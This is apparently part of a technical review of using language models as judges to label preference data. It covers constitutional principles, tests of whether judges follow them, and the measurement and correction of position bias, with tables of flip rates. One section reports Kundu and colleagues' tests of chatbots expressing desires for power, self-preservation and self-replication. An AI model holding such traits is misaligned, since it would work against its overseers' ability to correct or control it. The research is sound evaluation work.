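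The researchers say that the rewriting seemed to improve behaviour, but again they give no measurements. Only three of the final 16 principles contain a warning against preachy responses. Because the principle for each label was drawn at random, the warning affected about 19% of the labels, or 34,000. If the judge preferred a preachy response with a probability of 0.7 under the other 13 principles and 0.2 under these three, the average would still be 0.61. The preference model's bias towards preachy responses would then be weaker but not reversed. To reverse it, a developer would have to add the warning to more of the principles.

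### Short and detailed instructions

Lee and colleagues tested whether a longer instruction makes the judge agree more often with human annotators. The table compares the agreement rates for their base and detailed preambles, using prompts without solved examples. The last column shows how much agreement changed from the base to the detailed preamble when the judge wrote out its reasoning first.

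| Task | Base | Detailed | Change in points | Change with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 76.1% | 77.4% | +1.3 | +0.5 |
| Helpful dialogue | 67.8% | 67.6% | −0.2 | −1.3 |
| Harmless dialogue | 69.4% | 70.1% | +0.7 | −0.5 |

Both prompts were used to label the same pairs, so only the pairs whose labels differ can affect the difference between the two figures. If the labels differ on a share d of n pairs, the standard error of the difference is approximately √(d/n). None of the differences reaches about two points, which is what it would take to stand out from sampling error if each figure came from its own sample.

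With 3,500 pairs, the gain of 1.3 points on summarisation is larger than two standard errors only if the prompts lead to different judgements on fewer than about 15% of pairs. The standard error is 0.53 points if the judgements differ on 10% of pairs and 0.76 points if they differ on 20%. The study reports only the overall rates, so the summarisation gain is plausible but unconfirmed. The gain of 0.7 points on harmlessness would exceed two standard errors only if the judgements differed on fewer than about 4% of pairs, and the loss of 0.2 points on helpfulness is indistinguishable from zero.

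When the judge reasons first, the loss of 1.3 points on helpful dialogue is as large as the gain on summarisation, so the two should be taken equally seriously. Lee and colleagues suggest that summarisation benefits more from detailed instructions because it is more complex, whereas helpfulness and harmlessness are easier to grasp. A simpler reason may also apply, since a judge whose instructions resemble annotators' guidelines should agree with annotators more often, even if it becomes no better at judging summaries in general.

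### General principles against specific ones

A principle can be broad or narrow whatever its length. Kundu and colleagues asked whether one broad principle, such as "do what's best for humanity", could replace a list of principles aimed at particular faults.

The first round covered five traits that a chatbot might express: a desire for power, for self-preservation or for self-replication, a tendency to seek risks, and an insistence on having an identity of its own. A model generated questions to bring out each trait, and a small assistant wrote two responses to every question. The judge, a pretrained model with 175 billion parameters, then compared the responses under one of four principles written for that trait. In the second round, the same judge labelled the same pairs under one of nine principles about the good of humanity. Under one of these, it had to identify the response that was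 "less existentially risky for the human race".

The researchers trained a preference model on each set of labels, so the two models differed only in the principles behind them. They tested both on nine sets of about 1,000 questions, each with a harmless and a risky answer. One question is whether the assistant would say that it ought to shape the political and economic world to serve its own goals. A preference model passes if it scores the harmless answer higher.

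The specific principles did slightly better on average, though for some traits the general principles did almost as well. The general principles were weakest on self-identity, where the preference model chose the harmless answer nearly 60% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less closely connected to the good of humanity. A judge can apply a broad principle only when it can connect the principle to the case.

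A different test used 500 pairs of responses for which four crowdworkers had agreed on which response was more harmful, in the ordinary sense of toxic or unethical content. On this test, preference models trained with the general principles consistently beat the best one trained with the specific principles. The best model used general principles and a broader set of 97,706 questions, and it even outperformed a preference model trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. The broader set of questions explains part of the improvement, because it helped even when the principles stayed the same.

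These results support a single general principle less strongly than they first appear to. The "general" condition used nine principles, and three of them refer to the AI's own interests or desires, which is close to what the trait tests measure. The general principles also worked well on those tests only when the preference model had 175 billion parameters. The judge was the same size throughout, so the experiment doesn't show whether a smaller judge could apply a broad principle.

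Kundu and colleagues conclude that both kinds are useful, because general principles cover faults that nobody listed and specific ones give finer control. They also warn that a short constitution leaves important moral questions to an opaque model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) explains that a model fills in the meaning of "good for humanity" from its training data, so its interpretation may favour the perspectives best represented there, and developers may struggle to notice this before deployment.

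### Testing whether the judge follows the principle

A judge could look reliable without using its principle. The more polite of two responses is often also more accurate and less harmful, so a general sense of quality will produce the right label under many different principles. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) used AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs, each labelled by four people. A judge prompted to pick the better response, with no specific principles, agreed with the majority on about 73% of the pairs in their main test. If a judge given a principle reached the same figure, that would not show that the principle had any effect.

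Pairs on which two principles should give opposite verdicts are more informative. In the bicycle example, a judge might give A a probability of 0.45 when asked for the more helpful response and 0.10 when asked for the less harmful one. It would choose B both times, so its hard labels would show no effect of the change in principle. The log-odds of A, however, are −0.2 and −2.2, which lie one unit either side of their midpoint, −1.2. The judge responds to the principle, but its general preference for B is stronger. The midpoint is only a rough measure of that preference, because helpfulness and harmlessness are not exact opposites.

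Bai and colleagues proposed a larger version of this comparison, in which a developer would label the same data along dozens of behavioural dimensions, train a preference model on each set of labels, and study which models agree or conflict. If preference models for supposedly different qualities gave nearly identical scores, the judge would probably be applying the same standard to all of them.

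Reversing the labels is a stricter test, because a judge that relies on general quality will be wrong most of the time. Findeis and colleagues began with small artificial datasets of 30 pairs. In one, the labels followed arbitrary rules, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon to raspberry ice cream. In another, they favoured false, useless and impolite answers. GPT-3.5-Turbo matched the labels in both datasets better with suitable principles than without them.

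They then flipped every majority label in AlpacaEval. A model wrote principles to explain the flipped labels on some of the pairs, and GPT-4o used these principles to judge pairs that weren't used to write them. The last column shows what the agreement would be if each of the default judge's verdicts were reversed.

| Test pairs | GPT-4o, no principles | GPT-4o with principles | Default verdicts reversed |
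|---|---|---|---|
| 65 per run, six runs | 27% | 66% | 73% |
| 324 | 34% | 61% | 66% |

In the first row, the principles must have changed GPT-4o's verdict on at least 39% of the pairs, bringing it most of the way to a full reversal. This is good evidence that it followed the principles against its own preferences. The remaining gap doesn't necessarily mean that it failed to follow the principles, since a few sentences cannot capture every reason behind people's choices.

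GPT-3.5-Turbo received the same principles and did no better than chance on the flipped labels. Several of Anthropic's Claude models did better than GPT-3.5-Turbo with principles that GPT-4o had written, although some accuracy was lost in the transfer. Judges therefore differ in how well they follow a principle that goes against their default judgments, and developers have to test each one. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures themselves do not describe current judges.

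Repeating a principle may help the judge. The researchers normally removed near-duplicates from the list of principles, but on the flipped AlpacaEval labels the judge did better when the near-duplicates were kept. They suspect that repetition reinforces principles that conflict strongly with the model's own preferences.

### Principles that a model writes

The method behind these experiments runs constitutional labelling backwards. Instead of using principles to produce labels, it starts with labels and looks for principles that would reproduce them. Findeis and colleagues define the problem as finding the constitution c, a list of at most n principles, that maximises

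agreement(original labels, labels from judge M using c)

Their algorithm has five steps. First, a model takes one labelled pair at a time and generates reasons for the choice, phrased as instructions such as "select the more polite output". Second, the algorithm groups similar instructions. Third, it keeps one at random from each group. Fourth, a judge applies each remaining principle to the labelled pairs and answers "first", "second" or "not relevant". Finally, the algorithm discards principles that seldom apply or do not help, and ranks the rest by the number of correct verdicts minus the number of incorrect ones.

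The usual two-way question forces the judge to choose even when the principle does not separate the responses. When "not relevant" was also an option, a principle that favours numbered lists applied to only 12% of AlpacaEval pairs and 46% of Chatbot Arena pairs. The prompt that Bai and colleagues used in 2022 offered only (A) and (B), so something other than the principle must have decided the label for pairs it did not separate.

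When a principle applies, the share of human choices it predicts can show what people in a dataset preferred. Findeis and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to check suspicious principles against more than 13,000 human preferences. Choosing the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched 57% of the choices in Chatbot Arena and 58% in PRISM, and the principle applied to nearly every pair. Favouring neutrality over information matched 58% of the relevant choices in PRISM but only 41% in Chatbot Arena. A judge following that principle would therefore agree with most of the relevant choices in PRISM and disagree with most of those in Chatbot Arena.

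Principles that reproduce the annotators' labels may not be the ones the annotators had in mind. Very different lists of principles can reproduce the same labels equally well, and people who choose longer responses may be looking for detail rather than length. The method will also miss some biases, so the data may be biased even if the list reveals no bias.

Developers also can't trust a model's proposed reasons without checking them. When the researchers skipped the testing and filtering steps, agreement fell on every dataset, and the judge did no better than chance on the reversed labels. Evidently, many of the proposals sounded like explanations but were not useful as rules.

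A judge can also write principles just before it compares a pair. Findeis and colleagues built a baseline of this kind from PopAlign, a method in which a model derives principles for each new instruction from general guidelines about being helpful and harmless. The developer then doesn't have to write a principle for every kind of request. But PopAlign derives the principles without using human preferences, so they can make the model's existing standards explicit but can't correct those standards where people want something different.

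## Position bias: how it is measured and how large it is

A judge's verdict should depend on the principle and the content of the two responses, but it also depends on which response the prompt lists first. When researchers reverse the order, many judges choose the other response. Recent studies found judges that did this on a quarter or a third of pairs, and one commercial model that did it on about nine pairs in ten.

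### The swap test

The usual way to measure position bias is to have the judge compare the same pair twice, once in each order. In the bicycle example, the first prompt might list the instructions as (A) and the refusal as (B), and the second prompt would reverse them. A judge that prefers the refusal should answer (B) the first time and (A) the second time. If it answers (B) both times, it has picked the second position regardless of which response was there.

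Before comparing the two verdicts, researchers match each letter to the response it stood for. Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same response in both orders. The remaining share has several names, including conflict rate in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) and flip rate in *Reliability without Validity*, by Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026).

Consistency does not show which position a judge favours. Suppose two judges see 100 pairs in both orders, and each picks the same response both times on 70 of them, making both judges 70% consistent. On the other 30 pairs, one judge always picks the first-listed response, while the other picks the first-listed response on 15 and the second-listed response on 15. If an evaluator always listed one system first, the first judge would give that system an advantage, while the second would add errors that favour neither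 position overall.

A little arithmetic connects the two measures. Let f be the share of pairs on which the judge picks first place twice, and g the share on which it picks second place twice. If the judge always names a winner, the share of all its verdicts that go to first place is

1/2 + (f − g)/2

because every consistent pair contributes one verdict for each place. Norman and colleagues define position bias as the distance between this share and one half, which gives 0.15 for the one-sided judge and 0 for the evenly split one. Doubling the figure gives the smallest possible flip rate. A position bias of 0.15 implies flips on at least 30% of pairs, but a bias of 0 is compatible with any flip rate at all.

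A consistent judge that declares a tie in one order should also declare a tie when the order is swapped. Some studies count a tie followed by a win as an error, so their error rates include milder failures than a complete reversal. A tie option can also hide position bias. Zheng and colleagues found that their judges always declared a tie when the two answers were identical, but often chose based on position when the answers were merely similar.

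Chance can also change a verdict, so *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey, lists repetition stability alongside position consistency. To measure repetition stability, researchers run the same prompt several times without swapping the responses and count how often the verdict stays the same. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. If a judge changes its verdict on 30% of pairs when the prompt stays the same, a 30% flip rate after swapping is not evidence of position bias.

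A judge that gives consistent verdicts on repeated runs can still be badly biased. For example, a judge that always picks the first response would give the same verdict every time, whatever the responses said. Norman and colleagues found a less extreme version of this in Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two models that companies use as judges. Both scored at least 0.95 for reliability on repeated runs, but they had the two largest position biases of the 21 judges in the study.

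### A model of the order effect

The effect of order is easiest to analyse in log-odds, the scale that already links the judge's probabilities to the preference model's scores. The log-odds that the judge prefers response A are

s + b when A stands first

s − b when A stands second

Here, s is the judge's preference for A over B with the order effect removed, and b is the order effect. b is positive when the judge favours the response shown first and negative when it favours the one shown second.

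If s = 0.7 and b = 1, the judge would give A a probability of 0.67 if order had no influence. When A comes first, its log-odds are 1.7 and its probability is 0.85. When A comes second, its log-odds are −0.3 and its probability is 0.43, so the judge chooses B. The judge therefore picks whichever response comes first, despite its underlying preference for A. The bias also distorts soft labels. If a developer always listed A first, the preference model would train on a label of 0.85 and learn a log-odds gap of 1.7, more than twice the judge's underlying preference.

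The two verdicts disagree when s + b and s − b have opposite signs, which makes their product negative:

(s + b)(s − b) = s² − b² < 0

If a judge always gives its more probable verdict, swapping the order of the responses reverses that verdict exactly when |b| is larger than |s|. With b = 1, the verdict reverses on every pair where the judge's underlying probability for A is between 0.27 and 0.73. If s is 3, the log-odds are 4 and 2 in the two orders, so A wins both times. A judge that samples its verdict can also reverse it by chance.

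Close pairs therefore flip most often, so a judge's flip rate depends heavily on which pairs are in the test. Suppose the values of s across a dataset follow a normal distribution centred on zero. With a standard deviation of 2, a judge whose order effect is 1 flips on 38% of pairs. With a standard deviation of 1, the same judge flips on 68%. Comparing flip rates from two datasets can be misleading, because one may contain closer pairs. The pairs that developers label for training are often close.

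### Why one order cannot separate preference from bias

If a judge sees the pair once, with A first, and the log-odds in favor of A are 1.7, the judge could equally have a preference of 0.7 and an order effect of 1, a preference of 1.7 and no order effect, or a preference of −0.3 and an order effect of 2. In the last case, it prefers B. More judgments in the same order would measure the sum of preference and order effect, s + b, more precisely, but wouldn't show how much of it comes from each.

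A second judgment in the opposite order solves the problem:

s = (log-odds with A first + log-odds with A second)/2

b = (log-odds with A first − log-odds with A second)/2

With 1.7 and −0.3, these formulas give 0.7 and 1. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves this result for a model that also allows ties. Allowing ties lowers the probability of both responses but leaves the log-odds of A against B unchanged, so the calculation still works.

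*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows that researchers can sometimes estimate the order effect without swapping any pair. Its model gives each competing system a score and each judge an order effect, b. Suppose a judge compares X with Y, Y with Z, and Z with X, seeing the first-named system first each time. If the systems' scores are x, y and z, the log-odds that the judge prefers the first system are x − y + b, y − z + b and z − x + b. Adding the three log-odds cancels the scores and leaves 3b.

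An evaluator who always lists new systems first and older ones second can't separate the order effect from quality, because raising every new system's score by b would explain the results equally well. Comparing more systems in the same arrangement wouldn't help. If the judge's order effect is 1, a system that is always listed first would win 73% of the time against an equally good rival, and the evaluator could mistake this for better quality.

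Both methods assume that b is constant for a given judge, but it could change with the length of the responses or the subject of the question. Cai and colleagues tested the assumption in simulations where the order effect varied between pairs of systems. As the standard deviation of the effect rose from 0 to 1, the typical error in a judge's estimated average effect rose from 0.04 to 0.11. Assuming no order effect gave an error of 0.68. A constant b can therefore be a useful average even when it does not describe every pair well.

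### The first measurements

Lee and colleagues measured position bias in the three PaLM 2 models they used as judges. The largest model chose the same position in both orders on 18% of pairs, the middle one on 21% and the smallest on 56%. Random choices would produce 50%, so the smallest model's verdicts depended more on position than on content. The largest model favoured the response shown first, while the other two favoured the one shown second.

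Zheng and colleagues made the test harder by using 80 pairs of nearly identical answers. GPT-4 was consistent on 65% of them, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Claude-v1 on 24%. The judges could also declare a tie, so choosing verdicts at random would have given a consistency of about 33%, higher than Claude-v1's. Most of the judges favoured the answer shown first. With only 80 pairs, GPT-4's figure has a standard error of about five points. The near-identical answers also make all three judges look less consistent than they would on ordinary pairs, as the order-effect model predicts.

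The researchers also renamed the assistants in the prompt, because a judge that favours the name "Assistant A" will appear to favour the first position if the first response always carries that name. They found a name bias in Claude-v1.

Two later studies focused on position bias. *Large Language Models Are Not Fair Evaluators* (Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues, 2023) found that swapping two responses could reverse the verdict. *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Study of Position Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a broader study, found that sensitivity to order varied with the judge, the task and the difficulty of the comparison. Norman and colleagues cite both studies for flip rates of 25% to 50% across a range of judges. All these numbers describe older models, but the variation that Shi and colleagues found has persisted.

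### Flip rates of recent judges

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three small or inexpensive models on 1,120 pairs of answers. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of the pairs, Qwen3-4B on 44.4% and Llama3-8B on 76.2%. Random verdicts would be inconsistent on half of the pairs, or on two thirds if ties were possible, so random choice alone can't explain Llama3-8B's result.

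Specialised comparisons show similar rates. *LLMAdBench* (2026) had eight judges compare responses that contained advertisements, without any solved examples in the prompt. Across six criteria, the judges failed the swap test on an average of 31.4% of comparisons, and the best judge failed on 24.4%. The average was 28.9% when the advertisements were labelled and 33.9% when they were not. The labels may have given the judges a clearer difference to assess, though the figures do not establish this.

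Zhang and colleagues give more detail about the direction of the bias. They drew 1,000 pairs of summaries for their main experiments from SummEval, a dataset of 100 news articles with 16 machine-written summaries of each. GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 compared each pair in both orders at temperature 0 and were prompted to answer with one letter for a winner or a tie. The table counts the pairs on which each model's verdicts were inconsistent between the two orders.

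| Judge | First place twice | Second place twice | Other mismatch | Total | Order effect b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | 36 | 142 | −0.22 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | 29 | 329 | −1.14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | 113 | 908 | −4.70 |

If the comparison of the three judges covered all 1,000 pairs, they were inconsistent on 14%, 33% and 91% of them. The last column converts the study's estimates to the scale used here, which doubles them. With an order effect of −4.70, Claude Haiku 4.5 would choose a first-listed summary only if its underlying preference for that summary was above 99%. The threshold is 76% for GPT-4o-mini and 55% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

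These estimates are more reliable for ranking the judges by bias than for measuring the exact size of each judge's bias. When Zhang and colleagues tested their method on a simulated judge with an order effect of 4.0, it returned 2.8. The method assumes that large effects are unlikely, which pulls its estimates towards zero. Claude Haiku 4.5's true order effect on these summaries could therefore be even larger than estimated.

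Zhang and colleagues describe DeepSeek-V4-Flash as effectively unaffected by position because the range of plausible values for its order effect includes zero. That description seems too generous given the raw counts. Among the 106 pairs on which the judge chose the same position in both orders, it chose the second position 68 times, and a fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven less than 1% of the time. Its bias is small, but it was still inconsistent on about one pair in seven.

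### The same judge on different tasks

The largest collection of swapped judgments comes from Cai and colleagues. Twenty-one judges, 18 of them open models and three commercial, compared pairs from three existing datasets in both orders:

| Dataset | Prompts | Competing systems | Judgments | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 7,738 | 20 | 321,668 | 6.6% |
| MT-Bench | 1,199 | 6 | 49,172 | 6.7% |
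| PandaLM | 945 | 5 | 39,324 | 11.1% |

The total is 410,164 judgments. Cai and colleagues dropped a 22nd judge because it declared a tie more than half the time on every dataset. They also left the other judges' ties out of their estimates. This may hide part of the effect, since a judge might declare ties more often in one order than in the other.

The estimated order effects varied widely in size, and some judges favoured the response shown first while others favoured the second. Judges with larger effects generally had higher flip rates. On Chatbot Arena, the five judges with the highest flip rates were Mistral-Small 3.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-30B with reasoning switched off, GLM4-9B and DeepSeek-R1-1.5B.

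Claude Haiku 4.5 thus did poorly in two studies, but Norman and colleagues found much less position bias in it on 2,391 pairs from MT-Bench. Its position bias there was 0.041, which means that the share of pairs on which it chose one position both times was about 8 percentage points higher than the share on which it chose the other position both times. On the news summaries, the difference was about 79 points.

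Some of this gap could arise because summaries of the same article tend to resemble each other, while the MT-Bench answers come from six systems of very different quality. But an order effect of −4.70 would outweigh all but the strongest preferences, and it is unlikely that nearly every MT-Bench pair was that clear. More likely, the order effect itself changes with the task and the prompt. Zhang and colleagues allowed their judges to output only a letter, which may have increased the effect.

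The direction of the bias can also change between tasks. GPT-4o-mini strongly favoured second place on the news summaries, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) the first response won most of its verdicts on 21 of 29 questions. The count for GPT-4.1-mini was 17 of 29, which could easily be chance. The sample is small, but the reversal is a reason to state the task whenever a model is described as a "first-place judge". An order effect measured on one task should not be used to correct results on another.

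### Newer and larger judges

Norman and colleagues offer the best comparison across generations because they tested all 21 judges on the same MT-Bench pairs, in March and April 2026. Ten of the judges are recent frontier and open models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Their average position bias is 0.036, compared with 0.062 for the other eleven. Recent judges tend to have less position bias, but comparisons within model families are less encouraging.

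| Earlier judge | Position bias | Later judge | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.045 | GPT-5.4 | 0.083 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.047 | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.013 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.008 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.015 |

The bias fell in one of these four families and rose in the other three. If a judge flips on about 20% of pairs, each figure has a standard error of roughly 0.005, so the change between the two Claude models could be chance. The increases for GPT and Gemini are too large to be chance.

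Model size doesn't reliably predict position bias either. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no bias, while the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash had a bias of 0.125. In the GPT-5.4 family, the smaller model had less bias. Qwen 3 8B had the largest bias in the study, 0.192, which is consistent with the poor results of the smallest PaLM 2 model. But the five most order-sensitive judges in the study by Cai and colleagues include a commercial model and models with 1.5 billion to 30 billion parameters.

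Reasoning may reduce position bias, but it does not eliminate it. Norman and colleagues predicted that the three judges they classed as thinking models would all have a position bias below 0.05. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did, while GPT-5.4 reached 0.083 and DeepSeek V3.2 0.094. If these two judges always named a winner, the relation between bias and flips implies that they reversed their verdicts on at least 17% and 19% of pairs, respectively.

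Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 had the smallest values, both 0.004. Neither favoured one position much overall, but this value doesn't determine their flip rates. A developer choosing a judge would also need its flip rate, measured on pairs like the ones it will label.

### What is known about the cause

These measurements don't show why judges have a position bias. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the way models are trained and run, but offer no experiment to support this. The results do count against some simple explanations. Sampling noise cannot be the main cause, because strong biases appear at temperature 0. A general habit of favouring the first text would not explain why many judges favour the second. Lack of capability may contribute, but it doesn't explain why GPT-5.4 is more one-sided than its smaller version.

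The architecture of language models can lead them to treat the two responses differently. They generally process text from left to right, so they can use the first response when processing the second, but not the reverse. This does not indicate which response will benefit, and training could strengthen or weaken the effect.

Claude Haiku 4.5's preference for second place could also be partly a preference for the letter B. In the prompt that Zhang and colleagues used, "Assistant A" always came first and "Assistant B" always came second. A swap test can't distinguish between these explanations because it moves the responses but not the labels.

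Reversing the labels as well as the order would separate the effect of position from the effect of the label. If b is the judge's preference for the first position and n is its preference for the label A, the usual prompt measures b + n, and a prompt that lists B before A measures b − n. If the apparent order effect were 1.0 with the usual labels and 0.2 with the reversed ones, the effect of position alone would be 0.6 and the effect of the label 0.4. This method would require four judgments per pair instead of two, and it would not explain how the model came to prefer a position or a letter.

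## Randomising, swapping and modelling response order

Suppose an evaluator compares a new system with an old one and always lists the new system's answers first. The new system is slightly worse. Without an order effect, its log-odds of winning would be −0.5, and it would win 38% of comparisons. If the judge's order effect b is 1, the log-odds rise to 0.5 and the new system wins 62%. Adding more prompts does not correct this bias.

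The remedy that takes the least compute is to randomise the order for each pair. The new system's log-odds are then 0.5 in half of the comparisons and −1.5 in the other half, so it wins 40% overall. This is close to 38%, and the old system correctly comes out ahead.

### What random order does to training labels

A preference model scores each response separately, without information about its position in the judge's prompt. It can learn the order effect only if something in the text predicts that position. For example, if the judge favours the first response, and a developer always lists a large model's responses before a small model's, any feature more common in the large model's responses, such as headings, will be favoured in the labels partly because of position. The preference model will then reward headings. Randomising the order prevents this because headings no longer predict position.

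Response order is already random when one model writes both responses with the same settings and nobody sorts them, so the first doesn't differ from the second on average. Sorting responses by length, model or an earlier score removes this randomness, as does storing the human-preferred response first. If the developer forgets to shuffle a dataset stored that way, a judge that always picks the first response will agree with people on every pair.

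But randomising the order doesn't remove the order effect from the labels. In the earlier example, where s = 0.7 and b = 1, the judge gives response A a probability of 0.85 in first place and 0.43 in second place. Over many similar pairs, the preference model fits the average, 0.64. Without an order effect, it would have fitted 0.67. Randomising therefore turns the order effect into noise, but it also makes the judge's preferences look weaker than they are.

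### Averaging the two orders

Lee and colleagues ran the judge twice on every pair, once in each order, and averaged the two probability distributions. This gives 0.64 for every such pair, without the noise. The shrinkage remains, and it gets worse as the order effect grows. The table keeps the underlying preference at s = 0.7:

| Order effect b | A first | A second | Average | Score gap the average implies |
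|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.13 |

Cai and colleagues derive the exact relation. If u = tanh(s/2) and t = tanh(b/2), then

average − 1/2 = (unbiased probability − 1/2) × (1 − t²)/(1 − u²t²)

The last factor is 0.81 when b is 1 and 0.20 when b is 3. It is always positive, so averaging never changes which response wins, and an evaluator who only needs the winner of each pair is unaffected. But a preference model trained on the soft labels will have compressed scores. If the same model is also trained on human labels, the judge's labels will count for less than they should.

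Averaging the log-odds avoids the shrinkage. The two values are 1.7 and −0.3, their mean is 0.7, and the label is 0.67 again, whatever the size of b. But small changes in a probability near 0 or 1 change its log-odds a lot. If a judge gives A a probability of 0.999 in one order and 0.30 in the other, averaging the log-odds gives a label of 0.95. If the first probability is 0.99999 instead, the label is 0.995. The plain average is 0.65 in both cases. When a judge writes out its reasoning first, the last few decimals of its probability mean very little, so the plain average is probably the safer choice despite the shrinkage.

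In *Split and Merge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) added averaging over both response orders to a method that already queried the judge several times. Agreement with human evaluators rose from 60.9% to 62.5% for GPT-4 and from 55.6% to 58.7% for GPT-3.5. The human study had 80 questions, so these gains amount to between one and three questions and give only a rough idea of how much averaging helps.

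### Estimating the order effect instead

Cai and colleagues prefer to estimate the order effect b and remove it, partly because averaged probabilities don't correspond to a consistent set of scores. Suppose system X leads Y by 1 point and Y leads Z by 1 point, so X leads Z by 2. If b is 2, averaging over the two orders gives implied gaps of 0.45 between X and Y, 0.45 between Y and Z, and 1.05 between X and Z. The first two gaps add up to 0.90 rather than 1.05, so no three scores fit all the results. The ranking is still correct in this example, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the best approximate scores can still be close.

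A stronger reason is that averaging requires both orders for every pair, while their model, DIAL, can use whatever orders the data contains. They tested this with five order-sensitive judges. In one condition, the display was one-sided, with only 5% of the comparisons in the swapped order. In another, they also added eight artificial judges that responded only to position. Pooling all verdicts without regard to order predicted held-out human votes markedly less well under the one-sided display, while DIAL remained stable in both conditions. The choice of judges favours DIAL, since less order-sensitive judges would leave it less to correct.

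DIAL also works with hard verdicts, which have no finite log-odds to average, by combining many comparisons of the same few systems. Training data usually lacks such repeated comparisons, because each prompt comes with two responses that appear nowhere else. A developer can still swap the response order in a sample of the pairs, estimate b from the judge's probabilities on that sample, and subtract it from the log-odds of the rest. In the example, this gives 1.7 − 1 = 0.7. The sample must come from the same task and use the same judge prompt as the rest, since b can change with both.

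### Counting a disagreement as a tie

Zheng and colleagues used a stricter rule in their evaluation. A response wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders, and any other outcome counts as a tie. They call this approach conservative. They describe randomising the order as more aggressive and consider it suitable at a large scale.

The rule treats both positions alike, so neither system gains from its place in the prompt. But it discards weaker preferences. A response needs an underlying probability above 0.73 to win when b = 1, and above 0.95 when b = 3. Two judges with identical preferences can therefore produce very different numbers of ties on the same pairs if their values of b differ.

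The win rate also depends on how the evaluator handles ties. Suppose X wins 40 of 100 pairs in both orders, Y wins 20, and the other 40 are ties because the verdict changes with the order. Counting each tie as half a win gives X a win rate of 60%, the same as averaging the hard verdicts over both orders, while dropping the ties gives 67%.

Li and colleagues object to treating a judge's contradictions as ties, because they don't match the ties that people see. Five annotators compared pairs of answers to 80 questions, and the majority called a tie on nine of them (11.25%). Li and colleagues found no significant correlation between these ties and the judge's inconsistent verdicts (p = 0.73), but with only nine ties, the test could easily have missed a moderate correlation. The number of contradictions is a better argument against the rule, which would have declared a tie on 64% of comparisons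 with Llama 2 as the judge.

The procedures compare as follows for a pair with s = 0.7 and b = 1:

| Procedure | Calls per pair | Label for A | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, A first | 1 | 0.85 | Credits the order effect to A |
| Random order | 1 | 0.85 or 0.43 | Noisy, and shrinks preferences |
| Average of probabilities | 2 | 0.64 | Shrinks preferences |
| Average of log-odds | 2 | 0.67 | Needs trustworthy probabilities |
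| Disagreement as tie | 2 | Tie | Discards weak preferences |

### More pairs or second orders

Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls. With a fixed budget, a developer could instead judge twice as many pairs, each in one random order. The better choice depends on how much order affects the judgments compared with how much the pairs differ from each other.

Take the simple goal of estimating how often one system beats another. Let V be the variance of the order-averaged probability across pairs. Let D be the average of (half the difference between the two orders)². With N calls, the variance of the estimate is

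(V + D)/N for N pairs in one random order

2V/N for N/2 pairs in both orders

Adding new pairs is better than judging the same pairs in a second order whenever D is smaller than V. In the running example, half the difference between 0.85 and 0.43 is 0.21, so D is 0.21 squared, or 0.044. If the averaged probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.25 across pairs, V is 0.063, and adding pairs is better. With b = 3, D rises to 0.20, and judging the second order is clearly better.

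If the judge gives hard verdicts that don't vary on repetition, and one system's overall win rate is w, judging new pairs is better than judging the same pairs in both orders as long as the flip rate is below 2w(1 − w). This limit is 50% for evenly matched systems and 32% when one system wins 80% of the time. A judge that flips on a quarter of pairs is below both limits, so judging every pair twice would waste some of the judge calls.

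This calculation counts only the judge's calls. A new pair also needs a prompt and two responses, which may cost more than the verdict. An evaluator with a fixed set of questions, such as the 80 in MT-Bench, cannot add pairs, so judging each pair in both orders is an obvious use of spare calls. Using both orders is also worthwhile when each label has to be right, for example when people will read the individual verdicts.

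A developer who randomises the order should still judge some pairs in both orders, because the flip rate is otherwise unknown. Doing this for 500 of 5,000 pairs adds 10% to the number of calls. If the judge flips on 20% of those 500, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points, which is small enough to decide whether the rest need a second pass.

### Changing the prompt

Asking the judge to ignore the order is cheaper but unreliable. Li and colleagues used prompts that made this request, including one that told the judge to "avoid any positional biases" and not let the order influence its decision. Claude 2 still gave consistent verdicts on only 28% of pairs.

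Renaming the assistants made some judges more consistent. In Zheng and colleagues' test with nearly identical answers, it raised Claude-v1's consistency from 24% to 56% and GPT-3.5's from 46% to 51%, while GPT-4's barely changed. Before the renaming, Claude-v1 favoured the first answer on 75% of pairs and the second on none. Afterwards, it favoured the first on 11% and the second on 29%. Its preference for the name "Assistant A" had apparently hidden a weaker preference for the second position.

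PORTIA, the system that Li and colleagues built, cuts both responses into pieces and alternates them, so the judge reads the first part of A, the first part of B, the second part of A, and so on. The idea comes from the way people compare long texts, a passage at a time. PORTIA keeps every sentence and preserves the order within each response.

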